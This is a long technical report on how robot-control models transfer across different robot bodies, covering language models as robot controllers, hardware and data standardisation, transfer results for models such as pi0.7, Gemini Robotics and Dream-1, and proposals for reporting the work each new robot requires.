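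A network can also learn to infer a robot's properties from how it responds to commands. An encoder compresses the last few observations and commands into a vector z, and the policy receives z together with the current observation. All the robots share the encoder and the policy, and a new robot only has to move a little for the encoder to compute its z. As with a policy that is given a description of the robot, the training robots have to be varied enough for the model to learn what a given response implies.

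A model also can't infer from recent motion how far the gripper opens if the gripper hasn't moved, or how far the arm can reach if it has stayed near the base. In imitation learning, the previous command in a smooth demonstration is usually a good guess at the next one, so a model can score well in training by repeating that command without learning anything about the robot.

There is little direct evidence that VLAs infer the body this way. The smaller RT-2-X model did better with a short image history, but the improvement could have other causes.

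General-purpose language models adapt to recent feedback. In *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several of these models supervise a simulated arm. When the researchers deleted most of each episode's history, keeping the first ten turns and the last six or twelve, only one model did significantly worse, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the latest steps. Without the first turn, however, the models stopped following basic conventions and repeated themselves.

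### A language model above robot-specific skills

A planner can sit above controllers that engineers built or trained for one robot. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT Astra directs a real Unitree G1 humanoid through a library of skills: navigating, picking, placing, opening a drawer and picking from a drawer. Suppose someone asks for medicine that is out of sight:

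1. The language model searches stored images from an earlier tour of the kitchen and finds the right drawer.
2. It calls the navigation skill with a location, then the drawer skill.
3. The skill aligns the robot's hand with the handle, hooks it and walks the robot backwards, while a lower controller coordinates the joints.
4. The skill returns the outcome, and the language model picks the next skill or tries again.

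The shared part here is the language model, which supplies the perception and planning and whose weights do not change. The skills contain the motor knowledge, and another robot would need its own version of each one. The demonstrations took place in a kitchen new to the robot, but they cover only two requests and come without success rates.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) removed the ready-made skills and connected GPT-6-Astra to eight real robots, including single arms, a pair of arms with dexterous hands, mobile robots and a G1. The model had no demonstrations or training for any of them. For each robot, a person wrote a text with information such as the available commands, joint limits, camera positions and safety rules. Some texts also suggested where to grasp.

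The model could operate all eight robots, and its success depended more on the task than on the body. It succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, but in only nine of 23 at navigation and search on a mobile robot, and in none of 11 at inserting a plug. Coarse aiming, approaching and grasping evidently carried over to different arms. Precise contact did not, possibly because the model is weak at it on any robot and not because transfer failed.

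In this case, the robot-specific part is only about a page of text. But the text works only because software on each robot already turns commands into stable motion. On the G1, the model set joint targets for the arms and opened or closed the hands, while the manufacturer's controller handled walking.

### The choice of commands

The same report varied the interface on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark. Some versions let GPT-6-Astra send commands itself, and others placed it above a π0.5 model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the benchmark:

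| Who controls the robot | Success | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | – |
| GPT-6-Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 acts unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| GPT-6-Astra, joint angles | 9.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-6-Astra, end-effector targets | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| GPT-6-Astra, directions and distances | 18.1% | 1.9 |
| GPT-6-Astra checks π0.5's actions, four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| GPT-6-Astra checks π0.5's actions, with notes from demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

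Joint angles worked worst among the direct commands, as one would expect from a model that learned about space mostly from text and images. Using the language model only to plan didn't help either, because π0.5 still carried out each step badly. Success rose when the language model was shown each proposed movement of the end effector and could change it.

The notes in the last row are a robot-specific component that the language model made. Before the test, it studied demonstrations, then saved instructions, example motions, details of the robot's interface and small programs, including ones that calculate joint angles. The notes more than doubled success without changing any weights. Much of their content concerns the task as well as the robot, and the researchers found that the notes helped less on tasks unlike those in the demonstrations.

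Berman and colleagues found the opposite effect on familiar tasks. A VLA called MolmoAct did worse when supervised by any of the language models they tested than it did alone, partly because some models overrode good actions. On three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed alone, it sometimes succeeded when the strongest models supervised it. So a supervisor seems to help most where the controller below it is weak, as π0.5 was on RoboDojo. The language models also differed, since Berman and colleagues published in July 2026, before GPT-6-Astra was released.

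They found that the interface mattered even more for walking robots. No model could write code that made a simulated G1 stand up from the floor, but several could steer a four-legged robot through simple spaces by sending speeds to a pretrained walking controller.

### Sixty-one successes in a hundred

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The models worked as coding agents, writing and running programs to control the robot. Each model had five practice episodes for each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. The firm then tested it on ten new scenes per task.

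GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry made it into the washing machine.

Artificial Analysis describes the models as "directly controlling" the humanoid, but a separate controller probably handled balance and walking. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, whereas earlier models did badly at making a G1 stand up. If so, the score measures how well a language model uses that controller. The benchmark has only one robot, so it can't show whether a skill would transfer to another. It does show that, for at least some tasks, what a model needs to know about an unfamiliar body can fit into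 a folder of notes and programs.

Systems of this kind have improved quickly on real robots too. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% in a test by the robotics company XDOF, with 30 attempts at each of 16 two-armed tasks. GPT-6 Astra had averaged 19.6% two months earlier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in an index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every model designed for robots.

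Language models can't yet replace the robot-specific controller, mainly because they are too slow. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so they had to pause the simulation while the models computed. An arm on a fixed base can stay still while the model computes, but even there, GPT-6-Astra took nearly an hour per episode on a benchmark where it succeeded more than 97% of the time. For a new humanoid, somebody therefore has to supply a new page of text and also train or program a controller that keeps that particular body upright. Such a controller usually has few parameters but takes considerable work to develop.

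## What does standardising robot hardware gain, and what does it cost?

Developers can make robots more alike instead of training a model to cope with many different ones. They can use the same robot everywhere, put the same gripper and wrist cameras on different arms, or agree on how software stores and sends data. Standards bodies can turn any of these choices into a formal technical standard.

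| What stays the same | Differences this removes | Differences that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The whole robot | Most differences in joints, reach, gripper and commands | Calibration, wear, camera placement |
| The gripper and wrist cameras | Most differences in contact and in the close-up view | The arm's joints, reach and controller |
| The data format and software | Different file layouts and programming interfaces | What the numbers mean and how the robot responds |

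### One robot in many laboratories

The best-known shared research robot was used to record the DROID dataset at thirteen institutions, which all built the same setup to keep control consistent. Each setup has a Franka Panda arm, two adjustable cameras beside it, a third on the wrist, and a virtual-reality headset with controllers for the operator. According to *DROID* (2024), the project chose the Panda because it was reliable, relatively affordable, widely used in research and already available at most of the institutions.

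This gave DROID hundreds of scenes with one kind of arm and one set of commands. The GO-1 experiments showed that such variety helps even when all the data come from one type of robot. A shared robot also makes testing easier. *RoboArena* (2025) evaluates policies on DROID setups at several institutions, so a policy can be tested in many rooms and with many objects without having to control a new arm in each.

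ALOHA, another shared design, has two arms and suits fine work that needs both hands. Domae and colleagues say its main attraction is low-cost teleoperation. Newer setups are also cheap enough for many laboratories to copy. The two-armed setup in *MolmoAct2* (2026) uses only parts that anyone can buy and costs less than $6,000.

But setups built from the same parts can still differ. Each laboratory has to measure its own camera positions, and Xie and colleagues found that some of the positions recorded in DROID were visibly wrong.

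### Companies that build both the robot and the model

Companies such as Tesla and Figure build their own humanoids and train models to run them. Such a company can settle the coordinate frames, controller settings and camera positions before it records anything, so it doesn't have to reconstruct them from old files. It can also record on many copies of one robot at once. According to *HiFi-UMI* (2026), AgiBot collected 2,976 hours of data on 100 two-armed humanoids in a purpose-built facility of 4,000 square metres. That is more than eight times the data in DROID.

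Domae and colleagues agree that deploying many robots with the same body makes it easier to train a large policy for that body. A company that standardises on one robot also doesn't need its model to run on unfamiliar robots, and it can still train on data from other bodies where that helps. XPENG Robotics, for example, reduced its model's average prediction error on the IRON humanoid by adding a large pool of data from people and other robots.

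### Recording motion without a robot

The Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI) standardises only the end of the arm. A person holds a gripper and uses it to do the task directly, with no robot present. The original device produces training data in four steps:

1. The person squeezes a trigger to close the gripper. A camera with a 155-degree view sits on the gripper, and mirrors at the sides provide extra views that help a model judge depth.
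2. Software works out the camera's path by following visual features from one image to the next and combining them with readings from a motion sensor.
3. The camera has a fixed position relative to the fingertips, so its path also gives the path of the fingertips. The data also include how far the gripper is open.
4. A model learns to predict the gripper's next poses relative to its current one. The robot carries a matching gripper and camera, and its own software finds the joint angles.

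Like the training data for SPACE, the recordings contain measured motion instead of robot commands and leave out how hard the gripper pressed. The robot's sensors and motors have their own delays, which the software has to measure and compensate for.

The original device has several weaknesses, according to *HiFi-UMI*. The reconstructed path drifts over long recordings, and tracking can fail when the surroundings have few visible features or fast motion blurs the image. When a person uses two grippers, software has to infer their relative position from what both cameras can see. The HiFi-UMI device instead tracks both hands with a pair of cameras on the person's head. Its average position error is about 3 mm, compared with about 6 mm reported for the original, although the two figures come from different tests.

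### Can handheld data replace robot data?

The HiFi-UMI developers fine-tuned each of three models twice, once on handheld recordings and once on teleoperated recordings from the test robot. Each version made 160 attempts across four tasks: wiping a stain, folding a shirt, putting a remote control in a box, and sorting fruit and vegetables. The handheld versions had four fewer successes than the teleoperated ones with one model, five more with another and one fewer with the third, so the totals were equal. With 480 attempts on each side, the test could still have missed a real difference of about six percentage points.

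One of the three models started from a vision-language model with no robot training, so its handheld version reached this level without any robot data.

Each task had 3,200 handheld demonstrations, totalling 10 to 20 hours, but only about 300 teleoperated ones, totalling three to seven hours. However, the teleoperated data came from the test room, while the handheld data came from elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows that plenty of handheld data can match a typical amount of robot data, but not that an hour of each is equally useful. Unlike handheld recording, teleoperation ties up a robot, and each session also needed an assistant to reset the scene and watch for danger.

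The standard gripper was probably essential to this result. The test robot had the same gripper and wrist cameras as the recording device, so only the arm was new. In the simulated tests by Hwang and colleagues, most models also worked fairly well with a new arm but failed almost completely with a new gripper.

A matching gripper doesn't guarantee that the arm can follow a person's path. HiFi-UMI replays each reconstructed recording on a simulated version of the target robot and discards the roughly 2% that the robot can't execute. A robot with a shorter reach would presumably fail on more of them.

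### What Xiaomi still needed robots for

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (July 2026) used handheld recording on a far larger scale, with 100,000 hours across more than 1,700 kinds of setting, from homes to industrial sites. Labelling this much data by hand would have taken too long, so software cut the recordings into clips of equal length, and a vision-language model described how the gripper and objects changed in each clip. The labelling took about two weeks.

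The researchers pretrained versions of a five-billion-parameter model on different amounts of handheld data to measure how much it helped, then gave every version the same further training on data that included real robots. They tested the versions on tidying shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The robot data included these tasks, but not the test rooms or objects.

| Handheld data used for pretraining | Average success |
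|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| About 2,500 hours | 53% |
| About 10,000 hours | 69% |
| About 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours of pretraining data doubled the success rate, but going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added only six percentage points. Shoe tidying gained most, rising from 0% without pretraining to 75% with 20,000 hours. With 20,000 hours of pretraining, the success rate also rose with model size, from 61% at about two billion parameters to 75% at about five billion and 79% at about ten billion. The researchers lacked the computing power to extend this comparison to the full 100,000 hours, so the effect of the other 80,000 is unclear.

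Xiaomi's project page calls the amount of robot data "modest", but its own robots supplied over 7,200 hours, about 20 times as much as DROID contains. These data came from two-armed robots and robots on wheels, and they made up 85% of the examples in the second stage of training. The developers give two reasons for this stage:

- **Connecting the model to robot bodies.** In pretraining, the model learned to move a handheld gripper. It then had to learn to produce actions for real robots. The developers gave the gripper axes the same orientation in all the data, so that moving forward had the same meaning on every device.
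- **Teaching the model to follow instructions.** The automatic labels described what happened in a clip, whereas a user gives an order, such as "put the shoes in the cabinet". The second stage therefore used instructions, including on more than 1,000 hours of handheld recordings.

The model must also have learned from the robot data how to drive the robot's wheeled base and move its waist, since a handheld gripper records neither motion.

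The experiment can't show how many robot hours Xiaomi needed, because every version had the same second stage. The HiFi-UMI result suggests that a fixed pair of arms with matching grippers may need no robot hours for a particular task. A robot that drives around a home and follows many instructions has more to learn. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that Xiaomi released software for the robot-data stage in August 2026, so other developers can now try the model with different robots and less data.

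### What file formats leave open

RLDS, a format for robot recordings, stores each recording as an episode made up of steps. Each step contains the observation, the action and markers that show where the episode begins and ends. LeRobot combines a shared format with software for training models and running them on robots. It stores camera images as video, numbers in tables, and details such as the frame rate in a separate file. A laboratory that uses either format can load other laboratories' data in that format without writing a new program for each dataset.

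Neither format guarantees that the numbers mean the same thing in every dataset. One dataset might store seven joint angles, and another might store three position values, three rotation values and a gripper opening. Both have seven numbers in the action field, so a program can load them together without an error. Naming the fields helps, but the name "x" doesn't show whether x points away from the robot's base or along its fingers.

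In *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) draw on their work on an international standard to argue that a dataset should keep descriptions of the robot, the scene and the task together with the recorded movements, and preserve timing, units, calibration and coordinate frames. Timing matters because sensors record at different moments. If a gripper moves at 50 cm a second and its camera lags its joint sensors by 40 milliseconds, the image shows the gripper 2 cm from where the joint readings place it.

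A robot description file in the common URDF format lists a robot's rigid parts and joints, with their dimensions, axes, masses and limits. Software can use it to calculate the gripper's position from the joint angles, or to build a graph like the one OmniAct receives. But the file normally describes the robot's design, not the condition of a particular robot. It usually doesn't include the controller's gains and delays, or the measured positions of cameras that a laboratory has added.

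These omissions matter because two robots of the same design can respond differently to the same commands, as Lee and colleagues found with two Franka arms. A better format would have fields for measured calibration and response, but somebody would still have to measure both on every robot and keep the values up to date.

### Do formal standards cover actions and sensors?

China and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are working on standards for humanoids. 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued five standards on 16 November 2026, effective the same day. Two cover hardware, two cover training sites and training data, and one defines levels of robot intelligence from L0 to L5. The "SJ/T" in their numbers means they are voluntary industry standards.

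ISO's main project on robot data is 26264-1. Its scope, given in ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets*, runs from planning a dataset to retiring it, includes quality, security and privacy, and covers humanoids on wheels as well as on legs. The Pudong government's *China leads in establishing first global standard for humanoid robot data* (2026) reports that the working group has 58 experts from 12 countries and regions. ISO lists the standard as still in development, with comments on a working draft in circulation, although the Pudong article describes it as launched.

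| Standard or project | Status | Relevance to a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese standard for electric joints | In force | Common interfaces, performance measures and tests for joints in the torso and legs |
| Chinese standard for dexterous hands | In force | Rules for design, testing and delivery, meant to make hands easier to connect to robots |
| Chinese standard for training data | In force | Rules for collecting, labelling, checking, storing and sharing data |
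| ISO 26264-1 | Working draft | General requirements for humanoid datasets |
| Chinese standard for the "application framework and interface of embodied agent" | Being drafted | Possibly a software interface |

SESEC's *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* lists the last project. ISO also has a working group on electrical connections between industrial robots and their end effectors. So some standards work covers interfaces, but mostly those between physical parts. None of the standards in force appears to define a common set of commands or sensor readings for a model. The one for hands might come closest if its common interface includes finger commands. With only a connector standard, two hands could fit the same wrist, but the same command could close one halfway and the other completely.

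Data standards may eventually fill part of this gap. Liu and colleagues envisage a general ISO standard followed by separate parts for abilities such as manipulation and walking, and they explicitly don't want to prescribe one robot design. In Shanghai, the industry association SAIAS has drafted a data format for humanoid manipulation, *人形机器人操作任务数据集数据格式要求* (2025). Either could require datasets to state their coordinate frames and units, so that data could be converted without forcing every robot to use the same commands.

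Much of the other international work concerns safety. For example, Werner explains in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* that the proposed ISO 25785-1 deals with risk assessment and work alongside people.

China had developed over 400 humanoid models by July 2026, more than half of the world total, and in August its government proposed at least 100 key standards for them by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Yin Chengxin, an official at the ministry's standards committee, told the reporter 杨 (2026) that humanoid technology changes from month to month and sometimes from week to week. The committee wants to begin work on standards while companies are still developing prototypes. Starting this early could prevent incompatible designs from spreading, but it could also lock in a design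 before anyone knows whether it is good.

### Tasks that the standard body does poorly

Any fixed body is unsuitable for some tasks. A single Panda arm can't hold a bag open while filling it. The usual DROID gripper opens to only 85 mm, which rules out many larger objects. If every laboratory uses this setup, such tasks will be missing from the data, however much they collect.

Handheld devices have the same limitation, because people can demonstrate only what the gripper in their hand can do. According to *HiFi-UMI*, long, narrow fingers work well for small objects but less well for large or heavy ones. Its own gripper has narrow fingertips and a wider section behind them. The nine handheld systems it compares include trigger-operated grippers, finger sleeves and a glove that covers the palm, and they have one to six camera views. Developers haven't settled on one design, so "UMI data" from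 two companies may be less compatible than the shared name suggests.

Touch sensing may be the most important feature for a hardware standard to allow for. In an article by 陈 (2026), *加速技术迭代,筑牢安全底线,中国首个“人形机器人标准体系”出炉*, AgiBot co-founder Peng Zhihui estimates that nearly 80% of the industrial tasks that people do well and conventional automation does poorly depend heavily on touch. Peng sees the lack of a standard approach to touch sensors as the bottleneck. A standard robot without these sensors would be cheaper and easier to copy, but its recordings would lack information that many of these tasks need. Choosing a standard sensor too early could also cause problems, because skills transfer poorly between different types of sensor.

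### Suppliers and redesigns

A shared robot also makes its users depend on the company that builds it. Franka Emika, which made the arm used for DROID, filed for insolvency in 2023, and another robotics company, Agile Robots, then bought it. If a supplier stops making an arm, laboratories can keep their recordings but may struggle to replace broken robots or add new ones. Common mechanical and electrical interfaces would make switching suppliers easier. But a replacement joint that fits may still respond differently to commands, so the model could need recalibration or new data.

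A company that builds its own robot avoids some of this dependence, but it will probably want to improve the design. Recording 7,200 hours again for the new design would cost about $840,000 at the $117 an hour that Zhang and colleagues were quoted in China. A large company could afford that, though the time it takes could matter more than the money.

The old data would keep some value as data from a related robot, but how much probably depends on which part changes. If the results of Hwang and colleagues hold for models with broader training, a new gripper would reduce that value far more than a new arm would. A company with 100,000 hours of handheld recordings therefore has a strong reason to keep its gripper and wrist cameras the same. Standardising the gripper protects the data when the arm changes, but makes a later change of gripper much more expensive.

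A company can reduce the loss by recording its old and new robots doing the same tasks before it retires the old ones. Yang and colleagues found such paired recordings much more useful than unpaired ones when the robots' bodies differ.

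## How well do current models run on robots they have never seen?

Several companies report that their models work on new robots, but they mean different things by "new". To compare their claims, readers need to know which robots supplied the training data, how the target robot differs from them, what data or preparation it needed, and how many attempts were made and how many succeeded. Ai and colleagues give most of these facts for π0.7, Physical Intelligence's model from April 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that adapts to new robots with a little data. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduced Dream-1, which the company says needs no such data. The table also includes OmniAct, the model trained on simulated arms.

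| Model | Training data | Target robot | Data added for the target | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, folding shirts | Laundry on a small two-armed robot, other tasks on the target | Pair of UR5e arms | None | 80% success |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Several kinds of robot | Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen robots | Usually under 200 examples | Demonstrations without success rates |
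| Dream-1 | None from the target | Two-armed robots with parallel grippers | None | Clips from 27 simulated robots and a range of real ones |
| OmniAct | About 800,000 simulated arms | Franka and OpenYAM arms | None | 27 successes in 40 attempts |

### π0.7 on heavier arms

Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on fixed and mobile robots with one or two arms, all with two-jaw grippers. Much of the training data comes from light, six-jointed arms. The UR5e arms in the transfer tests are much longer and heavier, stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, and have different fingers. The training data included these arms, but no examples of them folding laundry.

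The tests form a series in which the source and target robots differ more and more:

1. Several kinds of robot had demonstrated setting a table, and the target was a small two-armed robot. π0.7 and its predecessors π0.5 and π0.6 all did well.
2. Only the UR5e pair had demonstrated putting a bag in a backpack and organising plastic containers, and the small robot was again the target. π0.5 did very poorly, while the other two still did well.
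3. The small robot had demonstrated putting a shirt in a bag, and a single UR5e arm had to do it. π0.7 was clearly the best.
4. The small robot had demonstrated folding towels and shirts, and the UR5e pair had to fold them. π0.7 succeeded at both.

Newer models worked across larger differences between robots, but they also changed in other ways. For example, π0.7 uses more detailed prompts and trained on recordings of earlier models controlling robots. Ai and colleagues tested versions that left out the extra prompt details, those recordings or the most varied tasks, but they didn't test one that left out the other robots' data. Transfer has therefore improved across the series, but these results don't establish that training on more kinds of robot improved it.

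For shirt folding, the researchers also compared the model with people. Ten of the company's most experienced operators controlled the UR5e pair remotely. They had an average of 375 hours of practice across all robots but had never folded a shirt with this one, and each made three attempts without a warm-up. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task on average. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time and completed 85.6%. (80.6% isn't a possible score for 30 equally weighted attempts, so the researchers may have counted or weighted some of them differently.)

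The operators made only thirty attempts, and even if the model made as many, a real gap of up to 20 percentage points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The result shows that π0.7 did about as well as skilled people on their first tries, which is impressive. But the operators would probably have improved with practice, so we can't infer much from this result about how well these arms could fold shirts.

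The version that scored 80% also used a second network, a 14-billion-parameter image generator. It generates an image of what the cameras should see a few seconds later, and π0.7 then acts to match that image. It generates a new image at each new step of the task, or after four seconds. Unlike an instruction such as "fold the shirt", an image can show a grasp that suits the target robot. Each image takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four H100 graphics processors, in addition to the one that runs π0.7.

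Ai and colleagues used joint commands in these tests because end-effector commands had shown no clear advantage with their earlier models. The Qwen team did find a clear advantage for end-effector commands when it moved its model to a UR5. The results probably differ because π0.7 had already learned from data on other tasks what the UR5e's joint commands do, whereas the Qwen team had fine-tuned its model on a single other robot. A common action format probably matters less once a model has some data from the target robot, even on unrelated tasks.

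In experiments, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Transferring a task to a new robot is still useful, because operators find the heavy UR5e arm hard to control precisely. A factory could record a delicate task on light, cheap arms and run it on heavy ones, as long as the training data also include the heavy arms doing other tasks.

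### Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025 as a model that "learns across embodiments", and compared three versions of it. The first was trained only on the target robot's data, the second on data from several robots, and the third on the same mixed data with motion transfer, a technique meant to help skills carry over between bodies. Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of adding other robots' data, and comparing the last two shows the effect of motion transfer.

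The benefit of the extra data depended on how much data the target robot already had. Every target robot had some, so the comparison can't show how well the model would work on a robot it had never seen.

Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, from July 2026, is a smaller model that runs on the robot's own computer and uses the same technique. According to Parada, developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot's shape, sensors and number of joints are very different. The announcement shows Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen robots doing various tasks but gives no success rates. The Trossen robot may be less new to the model than the other two, since Trossen also makes ALOHA's arms.

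It is hard to judge how impressive 200 examples are without success rates. In the UR3 tests by Yi and colleagues, ordinary VLAs did well on simple tasks with only 50 demonstrations per task. Learning one simple task from 200 examples would therefore be unremarkable, though learning ten difficult tasks from the same number would be a big advance.

The phrase "few hours" is also ambiguous. The announcement mentions a few hours of data in one place and a few hours of adaptation time in another, while the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, mentions a few hours of training. Two hundred one-minute examples would amount to three hours and 20 minutes of data, but recording them would take longer because somebody has to put the objects back after each one.

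*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the November 2026 model as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the earlier model's, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

These are relative gains, so the absolute success rates in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) are more informative. The new model closed a toolbox in 93% of attempts, up from 0% for its predecessor. It took down a hanging mug and put it on a table in 75% of attempts, up from 29%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, up from 0%.

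It also controlled Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, while a second model tracked the workflow. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. But Gemini Robotics 2 had already controlled the Apollo 2 in July, so this is evidence of reliability on a familiar robot rather than transfer to a new one.

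According to ifeng.com (凤凰网), Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or their length. A 96% success rate could mean 24 successes in 25 trials or 960 in 1,000, but 24 in 25 would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 80%.

### Dream-1

Dream Labs makes a stronger claim for Dream-1, which it released in October 2026. It says a two-armed robot with parallel grippers can start working once a user connects it to the company's online service, without any demonstrations or fine-tuning. Dream-1 is a world action model, which predicts both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. In February, the same team had adapted an earlier model, DreamZero, to a robot with YAM arms using 30 minutes of data, and the robot could then do tasks the model had never seen.

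The robots Dream-1 targets vary less than "robots it has never seen" suggests. 吕 (2026) explains in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, an article for the business outlet 第一财经, that the model receives images from a head camera and two wrist cameras and outputs the pose and opening of each gripper instead of joint angles. All the target robots therefore share a type of gripper, a rough camera layout and a form of command.

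In tests by Hwang and colleagues, replacing one parallel gripper with a different one made most models fail almost completely. If Dream-1 works reliably with different parallel grippers, it has overcome a serious problem.

The published clips can't show how reliable the model is. For each of 27 simulated robots, Dream Labs chose up to five runs to show, and a robot that succeeds once in ten attempts would produce five good clips in about 50 attempts. Another 21 clips show real robots. Transfer to some of these is probably easy, because a pair of light ARX arms isn't very different from the YAM arms the team had used before. The PR2, a research robot that came out 18 years ago, is a better test of transfer. Testers at 12 sites also ran the model, which at least shows that it can work outside the company's laboratory.

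吕 reports an average task score of 59% in an evaluation by Dream Labs, at about a sixteenth of the cost per attempt of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If the score gives credit for partly finished tasks, the robots could have completed fewer than 59% of the tasks. An average also hides differences between robots, which matter most to someone who owns only one.

Dream-1 doesn't control walking, driving, dexterous hands or the whole body. It also doesn't plan the path of the entire arm, so it can fail near obstacles, at joint limits or on a robot whose joints are arranged very differently. This is the usual weakness of end-effector commands. For these cases, the company sells fine-tuning based on a few demonstrations from the customer's robot, so some customers will still have to collect data.

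Smaller models give another reason for caution. The latent-action policy of Alvarez and colleagues never succeeded on arms it had not trained on. Dream-1 is a very different model, but we would need its success rates on individual robots to know how much better it does.

### What remains to be done on the target robot

A success rate also leaves out how much work people did to reach it. Domae and colleagues (August 2026) focus on this work. They use "embodiment gap" for the gap between what robots can share and what a particular robot can carry out. To see where the gap appears, they classified 21 robot-learning systems or groups of similar methods in two ways:

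- What the robots share. The five categories, from farthest from the motors to closest, are the meaning of a task, visual cues about where to act, the desired change in an object, actions or skills, and information about the robot's body.
- Where most of the work remains on the target robot. The four stages are connecting a plan to skills the robot has, calibrating the robot and aligning its control interface, making contact with the right force, and stopping safely and recovering after a failure.

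OpenVLA and handheld-gripper systems such as UMI both share actions, but they leave different work to do on the target robot. OpenVLA's outputs must still be aligned with the robot's controller. UMI specifies the motion more directly, but the robot has to turn that motion into stable contact.

Three researchers classified every group independently:

| Question | All three agreed | At least two agreed | Fleiss' κ |
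|---|---|---|---|
| What do the robots share? | 16 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 0.78 |
| Where does the work remain? | 10 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 0.33 |

Fleiss' κ corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P is the share of pairs of coders who agreed and P_e is the share expected by chance. On the second question, all three pairs agreed for ten groups, one pair in three agreed for another ten, and none agreed for the last. This gives P = (10 + 10/3)/21 ≈ 0.63. A κ of 0.33 then implies that P_e was about 0.45, so the coders did better than chance, but not by much. On the first question, P was about 0.84 and P_e about 0.28.

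Ten of the 11 disagreements about remaining work were between neighbouring stages, and most concerned whether calibration or contact was the main problem. Domae and colleagues later settled these cases by giving priority to the work that has to come first. The map is therefore fairly reliable about what robots share but only a rough guide to what remains. Some of the disagreement may come from unclear descriptions in the papers of what the researchers had to do on the target robot.

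### Safe stopping and recovery

None of the 21 groups ended up at the stage of safe stopping and recovery. Domae and colleagues say this doesn't mean the problem is solved, and conclude that it hasn't yet become a central aim of research on robot foundation models. The map alone is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it shows where most work remains, not what researchers are trying to achieve. A method that leaves calibration, contact and recovery all unsolved would normally appear at an earlier stage, so the category may be empty because no method is good enough for recovery to be its main remaining problem.

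Some developers are working on how robots handle mistakes and when they should stop or ask for help. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on failed attempts and on recordings in which a person stepped in, with the mistakes labeled. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planning model, can detect people nearby and stop the robot if they come too close. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests among other things whether the planner asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Domae and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a general model produces the motion and a higher-level system decides when to stop or try again.

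Even if a planner detects danger equally well on different robots, someone still has to work out what a safe stop is for each. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels another 10 cm if it can brake at 5 m/s², but 25 cm if it can manage only 2 m/s². A safety distance that is enough for the first arm could therefore be too short for the second. A fixed arm can also brake and hold still, whereas a humanoid that cuts the power to its legs will probably fall.

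### Why equal success rates can hide unequal work

Domae and colleagues propose that researchers publish a report card with every cross-robot result. Besides naming the source robots, the target robot and what they share, it would cover:

- the demonstrations and practice runs recorded on the target robot, and which parts of the model the researchers changed or retrained
- calibration and setup, including coordinate frames, cameras, the gripper and the command rate
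- robot time, repeated runs and resets, in which a person puts the robot and objects back in place
- emergency stops, unsafe contacts, human interventions and recoveries
- the final test, kept separate from any runs used to improve the system, and the causes of failure

They filled in the card for nine groups of methods, using the papers and their public supplements. For seven groups, they found no counts of safety stops, interventions and recoveries, and for three, too little detail about setup or calibration. These gaps are better evidence of neglect than the empty category on the map. The amount of target data varied widely. OpenVLA used 10 to 150 demonstrations, DeepMind's RoboCat used 100 to 1,000 examples, and Track2Act, which predicts how objects should move, used 400 recordings from a Spot robot.

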